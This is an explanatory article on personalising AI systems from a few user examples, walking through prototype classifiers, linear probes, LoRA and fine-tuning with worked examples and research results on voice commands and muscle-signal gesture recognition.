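# Adapting AI systems to one user from a few examples, and the risk of overfitting to that user's behaviour

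## What it means to adapt a system to one person

Personalisation, in machine learning, means adjusting a system that learned from many people so that it works better for one person. Phone keyboards, voice assistants, gesture wristbands and chatbots all start with a shared model, which a company has trained on data from a large group. This model suits the group on average but may suit a particular person badly, because she speaks or moves in a way that is rare in the training data or wants something the designers didn't provide for. A handful of her own examples is often enough to turn the shared model into an adapted model that serves her better. But so few examples are a poor sample of how she behaves, and the model can fit them too closely.

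### One command, from phrase to action

Suppose three people share a house and a voice assistant. When one of them speaks, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text. Another component then works out what the speaker wants, usually by choosing an intent, such as "set alarm", from a fixed list, and ordinary software carries it out. In *Personalized Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, Sarikaya and colleagues tested a system on requests to Microsoft's assistant Cortana. Its lists had 31 intents for communication, including "make call" and "send text", and 26 for controlling the device.

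Ana, one of the residents, wants a bedtime command that is not on the list. It would lock the front door, switch off the downstairs lights and turn down the heating. She records five phrases for it: "close up the house", "shut the house for tonight", "put the house to bed", "house off, please" and "lock up the house". These are her calibration examples, the few labelled inputs that a user supplies for adaptation. Researchers call one example of each class a shot, so Ana's command is a five-shot case.

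Commercial products already come close to this. In Apple's *Use Vocal Shortcuts on Mac*, the user picks an action, types a phrase and repeats it aloud, and the Mac processes the audio locally. But Ana also expects the assistant to respond to wordings she never recorded.

Five phrases can achieve a lot because the encoder, the part of a model that turns an input into an embedding, learned from many people before Ana bought the assistant. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. "Close up the house" lands near "lock the doors for the night" and far from "will it rain tomorrow". A classifier then takes the embedding and picks an intent. Since the encoder has already learned English, Ana's phrases only have to mark the region where her command lies. *Representation based meta-learning for few-shot spoken intent recognition*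 (2021) reports high accuracy in much the same situation, where a user adds a spoken command from one or five examples and only the classifier changes.

A large language model could also do the classifying, though it would be slower and not obviously better. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) compares the two approaches for distinguishing intended from unintended input to a mobile voice assistant. All six small classifiers on embeddings matched or beat the best language model. The classifiers took under 14 milliseconds, plus about 40 to compute the embedding, while the language models took 184 to 1,661 milliseconds.

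The next evening Ana says "I'm off to bed, lock everything". None of her five recordings matches that exactly, but she cares whether the assistant gets it right. Testing the adapted model on the five recordings would reveal very little, because they were used to adapt it. A fair test needs held-out data, meaning examples used only for testing. If Ana recorded twenty more phrases over the following weeks, the adapted model might recognise all five of the old ones but only twelve of the new.

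One possible reason is that every phrase in her list contains the word "house". A model that relies on that word to recognise the command fits the recordings perfectly, but it misses "lock everything" and may lock the front door when a housemate asks for house music. This is overfitting, in which a model fits accidental features of the calibration examples and does worse on new inputs.

The research often uses two scores, accuracy and macro-F1. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly. Macro-F1 combines precision (the share of inputs given a label that belong to that class) and recall (the share of inputs in a class that the model finds). It takes the harmonic mean of the two for each class and averages the results, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The difference matters for Ana because an assistant that handles 95 ordinary requests correctly and misses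 all five of her bedtime requests has an accuracy of 95% but is useless for the command she taught it.

### How much people differ

Adapting a system to one person is worthwhile only where people differ in ways that affect the result. Schneider and Vlachos (2019), in *Personalization of Deep Learning*, distinguish two such differences. People may differ in how often each class occurs. For example, one user may constantly ask for music while another never does. They may also differ within a class, such as when two users ask for the same song in different accents.

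In typing, the difference between users is partly physical. According to *Can Capacitive Touch Images Enhance Mobile Keyboard Decoding?* (2024), a touchscreen usually registers a touch below the spot the typist aimed at, and the distance varies with hand posture and the typist's mental picture of the keyboard. *KeySense* (2026) cites earlier work that reduced errors by fitting the expected position of each key to the individual.

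A speech recogniser that works well for one person can work badly for another. Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, tried OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on their own voices. It worked very well for Lobo. Condado has cerebral palsy and dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speaking, and the larger version of Whisper got about 30% of his words wrong. Training on a few hundred of his recordings, far more than Ana's five, reduced this to 12% on 100 utterances not used in training.

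Gesture wristbands read the electrical activity of muscles through the skin, and these signals vary with anatomy and electrode placement (*A Montage-Agnostic Encoder for Calibration-Light Cross-User Gesture Recognition from Surface Electromyography*, 2026). In *Why Personalization Matters*, Carminati, Braglia and colleagues (2026) recorded muscle and motion signals from 11 people making 53 movements. Their classifier reached an F1 score of 81% when the same people appeared in the training and test data, but only 20% on a person who was not in the training data. The first score is probably too high, because the researchers cut the recordings into overlapping one-second windows, and near-copies of a window could appear in both the training and test data. When they raised the overlap from 50% to 90%, the first score rose to 99% and the second did not change. The second score is therefore more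 trustworthy, and personal data improved it a great deal. After seven samples of each movement from the new person, the system recognised more than 65% of that person's signals.

Systems that recognise activities such as walking or climbing from motion sensors are much more accurate for some people than for others. Ul Haq, Brusey and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition*, tested 13 people on 16 construction tasks, each time leaving the tested person out of training. Accuracy averaged 77.5% and ranged from 61.9% to 88.7% across individuals. For the four people with the weakest results, adding 30% of their own recordings, or roughly twenty seconds of each task, raised mean accuracy from 68.4% to 85.2%. The drop in accuracy for unseen users can also be small, depending on the dataset. *Bridging Generalization and Personalization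 in Human Activity Recognition via On-Device Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports drops of 25.89% on one dataset, 6.00% on another and 0.74% on a third.

With chatbots, the variation is more in taste than in the signal. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 people judged each pair of answers to the same open-ended question, and they often disagreed about which was better. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless gives some reason to doubt that everyone needs their own chatbot. In that study, 530 people chose blind among four models' replies to a prompt of their own. They picked the model fitted to their individual past ratings 31.8% of the time, a model trained on everybody's pooled ratings 28.5%, and an unadapted model 22.0%. About two thirds of the improvement over the unadapted model therefore came from data that was not specific to the person.

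*Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to study which facts an assistant should remember. A classifier trained on a user's own history ranked a useful fact above a useless one about 76% of the time. One trained only on 19 other users did so 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Here too, some of what made a fact worth keeping was common to all the users and some was particular to each.

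Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, write this mixture as

θᵣ = θ₀ + δᵣ

where θᵣ describes the model for person r, θ₀ is the part that everyone shares and δᵣ is that person's departure from it. One model for everybody sets every departure to zero. A separate model for each person places no limit on the departures, and its estimates become unstable when data are scarce. Bi and colleagues conclude that neither extreme is generally adequate.

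### Where the change can go

The assistant can account for Ana's differences from the shared model in three places. The lightest option is to change the comparison rule. The encoder stays the same, and the assistant stores something new to compare embeddings with, such as a prototype, which is the average embedding of her five phrases. *BayaHAR* (Burzer et al., 2026) adapts activity recognition this way. With three seconds of data per activity, macro-F1 on unseen users rose by 2.76 to 33.44 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

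Another option is to change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. *LipLearner* (2023), a system that recognises commands mouthed silently at a phone, freezes the encoder and trains only a simple classifier on each user's examples. Condado and Lobo adapted deeper parts of the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

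The remaining place is the prompt, the text that a language model receives along with a request. Ana's five phrases, or a short description of her habits, can go there without changing the model. Liu and colleagues used an earlier version of this idea. Their model was the same for all users, but the system marked any words in each request that matched the speaker's own contacts or installed applications. "Call May" could then refer to May Lee for a user who had her as a contact. On device-control requests with application names absent from the training data, the marking raised intent recognition accuracy from 88.8% to 97.0%.

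*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) similarly sorts methods by whether they change the input, the model's parameters or the training objective. The choice of method affects the result. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants picked the model with a personalised prompt only 17.7% of the time, less often than the unadapted model, although the prompted model's shorter replies account for much of the difference.

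### A weighted definition

Wherever the change goes, someone has to decide how far it should go. Brasher, Roth and Wagle (2018), in *Sometimes You Want to Go Where Everybody Knows Your Name*, define success at personalisation as a weighted sum:

α · L(Xᵢ, Mᵢ) + (1 − α) · L(D, Mᵢ)

Here Mᵢ is the model for user i, Xᵢ is that user's data, and D is everyone's pooled data, including the user's. L is a loss, a measure of error, so a lower total is better. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much worse the model may do on everyone's data in order to do better on one person's. Improving one term often worsens the other. When Schneider and Vlachos fitted models to individuals' handwriting, results improved for the individual but mostly got worse on a broader dataset.

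Brasher and colleagues give a reason for including other people's data in a model meant for Ana: it can make the model work better for her. A model fitted only to a few observations of a user risks doing badly on new data from that same user. The pooled data help keep the model from fitting those few observations too closely, much as a prior belief does in Bayesian statistics. Brasher and colleagues suggest starting with a small α for users with little data and raising it as more arrives.

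They also compared one user's model with the averaged predictions of all users' models, in simulations that divided 400 strongly positive or negative words among the users and trained a sentiment classifier for each. With five users, averaging was about 5.5 percentage points more accurate on everyone's sentences and about half a point less accurate on the user's own. The single model is therefore preferable only when α, the weight given to accuracy on the user's own sentences, is above about 0.91. With eight users, averaging gained 7.5 points and lost 2.2, which lowers the threshold to about 0.77. With two or three users, averaging did slightly better even on the user's own sentences, so no value of α would favour the single model.

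The right α for Ana's household depends on who will use the adapted model. Google lets up to six people link their voices to one speaker. An assistant that can tell users apart could send Ana's requests to a copy of the model that only she uses, and it would then make sense to judge that copy with α close to 1. Training on five phrases would still require the pooled data to guard against overfitting.

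If the whole household uses one adapted model, D should be the household's own requests, and α should be much nearer 0, because D already includes Ana's requests in proportion to how often she speaks. Suppose Ana makes a quarter of the requests, and adaptation cuts the error rate on hers from 20% to 10% while raising it on her housemates' from 5% to 15%. In a private copy, this is a clear gain. In a shared model, the error rate over all requests rises from 8.75% to 13.75%, and adaptation is worthwhile only if α exceeds one third. A household might well choose a value that high for a resident for whom the shared model works as poorly as Whisper did for Condado, but data can't settle that choice, because it depends on a judgement about whose errors matter most.

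### Three questions

Any adapted model therefore raises three questions: whether adaptation helps this user on new inputs, whether it harms anyone else, and whether it serves what the user wants. The weighted sum covers the first two, provided that both of its terms are measured on held-out data. It doesn't cover the third, because both terms measure agreement with recorded behaviour, which is imperfect evidence of what the user wants.

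## Recognising commands by comparing them with a user's own examples

With a prototype, the assistant can learn Ana's bedtime command without changing the encoder. This can work from the first evening if the encoder places phrases with the same meaning close together and her five example phrases are typical of what she will say later.

### From five phrases to a decision

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, set out the standard version of the method. The encoder turns each example into an embedding, zᵢ. The parser, the component that works out the intent, then averages the embeddings of the nₖ examples of intent k to get that intent's prototype:

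cₖ = (1/nₖ) Σᵢ zᵢ

For Ana's command, nₖ is 5, so each number in the prototype is the average of the numbers at the same position in her five embeddings. The assistant's built-in intents also need prototypes, which the manufacturer can compute in advance from its own examples.

When Ana makes a new request, the encoder turns it into an embedding z, and the parser measures how far z lies from each prototype. The usual measure is the squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences between matching numbers:

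‖z − cₖ‖² = Σⱼ (zⱼ − cₖⱼ)²

Cosine similarity is a common alternative. It compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

cos(z, cₖ) = (z · cₖ) / (‖z‖ ‖cₖ‖)

Here z · cₖ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖z‖ is the length of z. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the parser scales every embedding and prototype to length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(z, cₖ), and both measures rank the intents identically. Without that scaling, the rankings can differ. Snell and colleagues got much better results on images with Euclidean distance than with cosine similarity. In *Training neural audio classifiers with few data* (2018), the two measures performed about equally at ten or fewer examples per class, and with more examples each did better on one of two datasets.

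A function called softmax converts the distances into probabilities:

P(k | z) = exp(−‖z − cₖ‖²) / Σₘ exp(−‖z − cₘ‖²)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the intents, so the probabilities add up to 1. Some intent therefore always gets the highest probability, even if Ana was talking to a housemate. The parser therefore needs a final step to accept the best match or reject the request.

Acharya and Fung (2020), in *Using Optimal Embeddings to Learn New Intents with Few Examples*, based this step on distance. They simulated adding a new intent, with 13 examples, to an insurance company's chatbot. The chatbot's neural network did badly on such intents, and in one run it recognised only 23% of the requests for the new one. Acharya and Fung added a distance check before the network. If a request's average distance to the 13 examples was below a threshold, the chatbot chose the new intent;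 otherwise, the network classified the request. They picked the threshold that scored best on a separate set of labelled requests, which Ana doesn't have.

A stricter confidence threshold reduces errors but leaves more requests unanswered. Basu (2026), in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, measured this for a small classifier given eight examples of each of eight kinds of assistant command. When it answered every request, it was right 92.4% of the time. With a moderate threshold, it answered 88.0% of requests and got 95.4% of those right. With a stricter one, it answered 58.5% and got 98.6% of those right.

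Thresholds also don't carry over from one encoder to another. Marcovitz (2026), in *Signals and Queries*, compared customers' messages with example phrases to find which of a company's policies applied. The best cutoff for cosine similarity was 0.225 with Google's embedding model and 0.275 with OpenAI's. An assistant that updates its encoder would have to reset its thresholds and embed Ana's five phrases again.

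### A worked example in two dimensions

Two dimensions are enough to show the calculation. Suppose intent A has examples at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), and intent B has examples at (0.2, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.7). Averaging gives a prototype of (0.7, 0.3) for A and (0.3, 0.8) for B. A new request lands at (0.4, 0.6), and its squared distances are:

- to A: (0.4 − 0.7)² + (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.18
- to B: (0.4 − 0.3)² + (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.05

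The parser assigns the request to B. Cosine similarity gives the same result, at 0.97 for B and 0.84 for A. Softmax gives B a probability of only 53%, but this depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying both distances by 20 before applying softmax would raise it to 93% without changing the choice, so neither percentage measures how often the parser is right.

Suppose the user adds an odd third example of A at (0.1, 0.9), perhaps because she said the wrong phrase. A's prototype moves to (0.5, 0.5). The request's squared distance to A falls to 0.02, while its distance to B is still 0.05, so the request now goes to A. One example changed the result because it makes up a third of the average. If A had started with four ordinary examples averaging (0.7, 0.3), the odd one would have moved the prototype only to (0.58, 0.42), and the request would have stayed with B. Pulling the user's prototype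 towards the average for all users would also limit the effect of an odd example.

### A linear classifier without training

The Euclidean rule is a simpler classifier than it looks. Snell and colleagues show this by expanding the square:

−‖z − cₖ‖² = −z · z + 2cₖ · z − cₖ · cₖ

The first term is the same for every intent, so it can't affect which one wins. The rest is a weighted sum of the numbers in z plus a constant:

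scoreₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ, where wₖ = 2cₖ and bₖ = −cₖ · cₖ

This is a linear classifier whose weights are computed directly from the averages. In the example, before the odd phrase, A has weights (1.4, 0.6) and constant −0.58, and B has weights (0.6, 1.6) and constant −0.73. The request at (0.4, 0.6) scores 0.34 for A and 0.47 for B. The difference of 0.13 equals the difference between the two squared distances.

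A linear probe is a new linear output layer trained on embeddings from an unchanged encoder. It can draw the same straight boundaries between intents as prototype comparison. But training adjusts the probe's weights to separate the examples of different intents, whereas each prototype depends only on the examples of its own intent.

### Matching single examples instead of averages

Nearest-neighbour matching compares a new request with individual examples rather than with their average. In *Intent Classification on Low-Resource Languages with Query Similarity Search* (2025), the parser stores each example's embedding and intent. It finds the stored examples most similar to the request, by cosine similarity, and takes a majority vote among their intents.

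An odd example then causes errors in a different place. The request at (0.4, 0.6) is still assigned to B, because its nearest neighbour is still B's example at (0.4, 0.7). But a request at (0.1, 0.8) is now closest to the odd example and is assigned to A, although the prototypes would assign it to B. A vote among the three nearest examples assigns it to B again.

Nearest-neighbour matching also suits a command that a user phrases in two unrelated ways. If Ana recorded both "close up the house" and "I'm off to bed", their average might resemble neither. Keeping the examples separate, or using two prototypes for the command, would avoid this. With only one example per intent, the prototype is that example, so the two methods are the same.

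With more examples, averaging usually smooths out chance differences in wording. On a test with five classes of image and five examples of each, Snell and colleagues reached 68% accuracy with prototypes, against 50% for a nearest-neighbour baseline. Part of that gap may come from the encoders, since Snell and colleagues trained theirs specifically to work with prototypes.

### Filling in times, rooms and names

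To carry out "turn down the bedroom heating at ten", the parser has to recognise the intent and fill its slots, which are the details the action requires. Here the slots are a room and a time.

A single embedding of a whole phrase is a poor source for details such as the time of an alarm. "Set an alarm for six" and "set an alarm for seven" should have nearly identical embeddings so that both match the same intent, but then little in the embeddings distinguishes the hours. A slot-filling parser therefore needs a vector for every word.

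Krone, Zhang and Diab (2020), in *Learning to Classify Intents and Slot Labels Given a Handful of Examples*, extended prototypes in this way. Their encoder computes a vector for each word from that word and the ones before it, which helps distinguish the time in "lights off at ten" from the quantity in "buy ten light bulbs". The prototype for each slot label, such as "time", is the average of the vectors of all the words with that label in the examples. Words outside any slot have their own label. For a new request, the parser compares each word's vector with the label prototypes and applies the same softmax as for intents.

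Krone and colleagues also built one of the first benchmarks for learning intents and slots together from a few examples. It covers air travel, assistant commands, and navigation and events, and tests intents that were absent from the encoder's training data. In the smaller of its two settings, intents had an average of 3.6 to 5.2 examples each, depending on the dataset. Krone and colleagues compared prototypes with two other methods, one of which froze the encoder and trained new output layers. Across 36 combinations of dataset, encoder and setting, prototypes gave the best intent accuracy in 27 and the best slot results in 35.

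Slots were much harder to identify than intents. With one encoder, prototypes identified 84% of intents for assistant commands, but their F1 score on slots was only 60%, counting a slot as correct only if every word in it was right. For air travel, the figures were 66% and 34%. The trained output layers did far worse on slots, at 22% and 7%, but they had only ten training steps, which may have been too few.

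Ana's bedtime command avoids the difficulty because its three actions never vary. For commands that do vary, Basu separates the details from the intent. "Check email from Alice" becomes a request to retrieve email plus the name Alice, so a user needn't record an example for every contact. Most people name times and dates in similar ways, so a shared model could extract these for everyone. Ana would then need to supply examples only for her own names for things.

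### Averages against trained classifiers

Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, compared prototypes with a linear probe on the same embeddings. The encoder was MiniLM, a small model that outputs 384 numbers per sentence. With five examples per class, averaged over ten random selections of examples, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Classes | Nearest prototype | Linear probe |
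|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (banking requests) | 77 | 76.8% | 79.7% |
| CLINC150 (varied assistant requests) | 150 | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 52.6% | 47.2% |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 71.5% | 71.6% |

For intents, training the output layer gains at most three points over prototypes, and that gain depends on tuning. Qu chose the strength of the probe's regularisation, a penalty on large weights, by testing on parts of the five examples per class. The default setting scored 3 to 4 points lower, which would have put prototypes level or ahead on both intent datasets.

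Prototypes are less dependable with some other encoders. Qu also tested E5-Mistral, a large language model converted to produce embeddings, and a classifier that gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. This classifier beat prototypes in all 16 tests on E5-Mistral, by 7.1 points on average, but lost to them in all 16 on BGE-large, a conventional sentence encoder. Plain Euclidean distance treats every direction alike, which works only if the useful directions already have enough weight in the encoder's embeddings.

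Commands that score as similar often differ in meaning. Basu found a cosine similarity of 0.91 between "check email" and "send email", but only about 0.65 between "Check NVDA price" and "What's NVDA trading at?", which mean the same thing. Ana's "lock up the house" could score just as close to "unlock the house". A classifier can learn to tell such commands apart if its training includes examples of what a command does not mean. Marcovitz trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each policy on ten phrases that should trigger it and ten near-misses. Dropping the near-misses and scoring messages by their similarity to the closest triggering phrase lowered a summary measure of precision and recall from 0.47 to 0.42. Ana's assistant could ask her for a few phrases that should not lock the door.

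The broadest recent comparison is *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026). It uses the internal activations of seven language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, as they read a prompt. One training-free method, VecStat, averages the activations over the prompt and compares the result with stored statistics for each category. Its cosine version is essentially a prototype classifier. A cruder method, NormStat, keeps only the overall size of the activations. The trained alternatives are a linear layer and small neural networks.

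Training made little difference when categories were easy to tell apart. With the model Qwen3-8B, the cosine version of VecStat identified programming languages with 99.3% accuracy, and the best trained classifiers reached 99.97%. But on seven branches of mathematics, VecStat averaged 55% and a trained network averaged 79%. VecStat recognised 2% of prealgebra problems, compared with the network's 53%. Comparing examples with category averages fails in this way when categories overlap, because most examples of one category can be closer to another category's average.

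VecStat did better than the comparable trained network on ambiguous prompts. Chen and colleagues mixed mathematics and code in known proportions and used each classifier to estimate the probability that the prompt was mathematics. With Qwen3-1.7B, VecStat's typical error was 0.12 when the code came first and 0.09 when the mathematics came first, compared with 0.25 and 0.18 for the trained network.

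Chen and colleagues also disguised mathematics problems as programming tasks. With Qwen3-8B, VecStat recognised 79% of the lightly disguised problems and 55% of the moderately disguised ones, while the trained network recognised 13% and 4%. Nearly all the methods recognised none of the most heavily disguised problems. They suggest that coding vocabulary moves a prompt across the boundary that a trained classifier has learned.

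These results somewhat exaggerate the robustness of training-free methods. Every disguised prompt was a mathematics problem, so a classifier biased against labelling prompts as code would score well. With the largest model, NormStat got 92% of the lightly disguised problems right, but it recognised only 25% of the genuine programming problems in one test set. VecStat recognised over 95% of those, so this bias doesn't explain its results. But its lead over trained networks was sometimes small. With the largest model, VecStat identified 65% of the lightly disguised problems, and one trained network identified 62%.

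Chen and colleagues used between 165 and 2,000 examples per category, so their findings and their argument about computation and storage may not hold for five. Adding a category to a training-free method requires statistics only for that category, whereas a trained classifier covering all the categories has to be retrained on all of them, with the old embeddings either stored or recomputed. For 1,000 categories on the largest model, storing the embeddings would take about 20 gigabytes, compared with 1.7 megabytes for NormStat's statistics.

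The saving in storage and training time is trivial for Ana. Five phrases for each of 58 intents, at 384 numbers per phrase, take up less than half a megabyte, and Qu's probes trained in under a tenth of a second on a dataset with six classes. Marcovitz's design gives each command its own classifier, which takes about two milliseconds to fit, so the other commands don't need retraining.

### SetFit and other small encoders

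SetFit (sentence transformer fine-tuning) also adjusts the encoder itself. It first pairs up the examples and uses contrastive training, which moves the embeddings in a pair closer together if the examples share an intent and farther apart if they don't. It then trains a classifier on the new embeddings.

Pairing produces many training examples from a few phrases. Five phrases for one intent yield ten matching pairs, and five for each of 77 intents yield 73,920 pairs in all. But the pairs contain only the wording of the original phrases, so the encoder can't learn from them how else Ana might speak. The number of pairs also grows roughly with the square of the number of phrases, which may be why *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) found SetFit intractable to train on some datasets with more than ten categories.

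*Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (2022), the original SetFit paper, reports that SetFit scored 62.3 on average with eight examples per class. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 63.4 but needed about 19 times as much computation.

Newer results give less reason to prefer SetFit to an unchanged encoder. On both of Qu's intent datasets, SetFit beat the linear probe with two examples per intent but fell behind as the number grew. It needed ten examples per intent to reach 80.1% on Banking77, about what the probe achieved with five. SetFit scored similarly in Basu's tests with eight examples, reaching 77.9% on Banking77 and 85.9% on CLINC150. It did better on a set of only eight commands, scoring 91.1%, while a language model with 20 billion parameters scored 68.8% without receiving any examples.

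SetFit does worse when each category covers many unrelated requests. In Basu's own dataset, "find a recipe", "get directions" and "recommend a movie" all count as web searches. The paper gives SetFit's accuracy on this dataset as 55.3% in its main results and 21.6% in a later comparison, both with eight examples per category.

The encoder's earlier training can matter more than any of these choices. *Few-Shot Query Intent Detection via Relation-Aware Prompt Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested BERT, an older language model, on real chatbot queries, which are often informal and noisy. After fine-tuning on five examples of each intent, BERT identified the intent correctly only 33% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues first trained it on the service's unlabelled conversations, and also gave it the names of the intents, accuracy rose to 64%. A manufacturer could do this kind of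 preparation once for all its users, before Ana records anything.

Adjusting the encoder for one user can move the embeddings of all phrases, including those for commands that Ana never retaught. The assistant must then recompute every stored prototype, and a request that it used to recognise may now be closer to the wrong one. Changing only the prototypes avoids this side effect because the encoder stays the same.

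## Retraining part or all of a model for one user

A prototype is an average of embeddings, so if the encoder barely distinguishes two of a user's gestures, averaging her examples won't separate them. The alternative is to train the model on her examples, changing a single output layer, every weight, or something in between.

### How much to change

The smallest change is a linear probe, which trains only the output layer. Training looks for the weights W and constants b that minimise

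(1/N) Σᵢ −log P(yᵢ | zᵢ) + (λ/2) ‖W − W₀‖²

Here yᵢ is the correct intent for example i, and N is the number of examples. The first term is large when the probe gives the correct intents a low probability. The second term, the regularisation penalty, grows as the weights move away from reference weights W₀, and λ sets its strength.

The penalty matters when there are few examples. Five phrases for each of Ana's 58 intents make 290 examples, fewer than the 384 numbers in each embedding, so a probe can almost always separate them perfectly. Without a penalty, training would then keep increasing the weights, which would make the probe's predictions more and more confident.

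W₀ is usually zero, but it can also encode prior knowledge. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) sets W₀ from the names of the classes in an image classifier and weakens the penalty as the number of labelled images grows. With encoders trained to match pictures to text, a class name helped about as much as four to eight labelled images. Ana's name for her command might help the assistant in a similar way.

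A probe for 58 intents takes up about 90 kilobytes. The device runs the encoder once on each phrase, and training then needs only the embeddings.

Adapters change what happens inside the model. An adapter is a small module that compresses a layer's output h, applies a simple nonlinear function f, expands the result and adds it back:

h′ = h + U · f(D · h)

If U is zero, the adapter does nothing, so training can start from the shared model's exact behaviour. If the layer is 768 numbers wide and the compressed width is 64, D and U together have 98,304 weights, or about 0.4 megabytes. For each user, the device stores only the adapters, but to train them it must work backwards through the layers above them to find how each weight affects the error.

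Kang, Mahendra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Personalized Intelligence at Scale*, avoided most of that computation by keeping BERT frozen and placing one larger module on top of it. Each user's module took 10 to 21 megabytes, compared with 417 for a complete copy of the model. On a dataset with seven intents, the module's F1 score was as high as 97%, close to the 99% from full fine-tuning. With 150 intents, it reached only 77%, compared with 96% from full fine-tuning.

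LoRA corrects the existing weight matrices. It replaces a matrix W with

W + BA

and trains only B and A. If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, B is d_out by r and A is r by d_in, where the rank r is a small number. The correction therefore has r(d_in + d_out) weights. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 16,384 weights, compared with 1,048,576 in W.

*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) applied LoRA at this rank to two matrices in each of the 24 layers of RoBERTa-large, a language model. The corrections took up about 3 megabytes per task, compared with 1.4 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. Training still sends every example forwards and backwards through the model, but the device needs gradients and optimiser records only for A and B. After training, the device can add BA to W, so LoRA needn't slow down the assistant's responses.

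Full fine-tuning trains every weight and stores a complete model for each user. Adam, a common training algorithm, stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight, so fine-tuning RoBERTa-large takes nearly six gigabytes of memory, not counting the intermediate results for each example. A phone may not have that much free, but a small gesture encoder needs far less.

### Four ways to use the same gestures

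Odeyemi and Zhang (2026), in *Personalising a Cross-User Surface Electromyography Encoder Under a Small Calibration Budget*, tested how much accuracy the extra training adds. They used muscle-signal recordings from 77 people in three public databases. DB1 has 27 people and 52 gestures, recorded at 100 readings a second. DB2 has 40 people and 49 gestures at 2,000 readings a second, and DB5 has ten people and 41 gestures at 200 readings a second. All three also include rest as a class.

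For each person, Odeyemi and Zhang trained an encoder with 3.3 million weights on everyone else in the same database. They then adapted four copies of it to that person, using the same labelled repetitions of each gesture, and tested them on other repetitions. The first copy used prototypes and cosine similarity. For the second, they trained only the output layer, as a linear probe. They trained the whole model for the other two, one with a single learning rate and one with the encoder learning at a tenth of the output layer's rate ("slower encoder" below).

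They also trained a simple classifier on the new user's repetitions alone, without any encoder. It applies linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, to basic features of the signal such as its average size and how often it crosses zero. Clinics still use classifiers of this kind to control prosthetic hands. The macro-F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Database | Repetitions | Unadapted | Linear probe | Prototypes | Slower encoder | Full fine-tuning | User-only classifier |
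|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB1 | 1 | 0.103 | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.380 | 0.523 | 0.363 |
| DB1 | 3 | 0.103 | 0.421 | 0.671 | 0.741 | 0.830 | 0.593 |
| DB2 | 1 | 0.198 | 0.368 | 0.576 | 0.707 | 0.796 | 0.671 |
| DB2 | 3 | 0.198 | 0.694 | 0.721 | 0.927 | 0.967 | 0.857 |
| DB5 | 1 | 0.154 | 0.194 | 0.261 | 0.267 | 0.325 | 0.579 |
| DB5 | 3 | 0.154 | 0.253 | 0.378 | 0.490 | 0.588 | 0.802 |

Full fine-tuning was the best way to adapt the encoder at every number of repetitions. Even with one repetition, it beat prototypes for all 27 people in DB1, all 40 in DB2 and nine of the ten in DB5. This is some evidence that training every weight on so little data does not necessarily overfit, at least when the test data comes from the same recording session.

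Prototypes recovered 52% to 78% of full fine-tuning's gain over the unadapted encoder. They needed no training and no personal copy of the weights, so a device could compute them as soon as the user had put it on and made the gestures. But prototypes require more effort from the user. In every database, full fine-tuning did better with two repetitions of the gestures than prototypes did with four or five.

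Fine-tuning also helped the people for whom prototypes worked worst. In DB1, with five repetitions, individual scores ranged from 0.560 to 0.877 using prototypes and from 0.823 to 0.974 after full fine-tuning. The person with the lowest prototype score reached 0.863 after fine-tuning.

In DB5, however, the user-only classifier beat every adapted encoder by a wide margin. Odeyemi and Zhang attribute this to the database's small size, which left only nine people to train each encoder. Their companion paper, *A Montage-Agnostic Encoder for Calibration-Light Cross-User Gesture Recognition from Surface Electromyography*, casts doubt on that explanation, because the encoder still beat the user-only classifier by 0.069 when trained on only nine users from DB2. The companion paper gives more weight to the user-only classifier's performance, which depends on signal quality. But that classifier scored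 higher in DB2, where the encoder won, than in DB5.

Too little training of the shared encoder may be part of the reason. In the companion paper, longer training raised the DB2 score from 0.383 to 0.989, moving it from well below the user-only classifier's score to above it. The DB5 score rose only from 0.468 to 0.647. Whatever the cause, a developer should compare an adapted model with both the unadapted model and a model trained only on the user's data.

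All these tests were offline, on recordings of people with intact limbs, and each stayed within a single session. They don't show how well the adapted models would work after the user took the electrodes off and put them back on, or for someone with an amputation.

### Whether a new output layer is enough

Odeyemi and Zhang conclude from the probe's poor scores that adding a new classifier to a good encoder isn't enough. They think straight boundaries between embeddings can't separate a new user's gestures, so either the encoder must change or the classifier must measure distances to prototypes.

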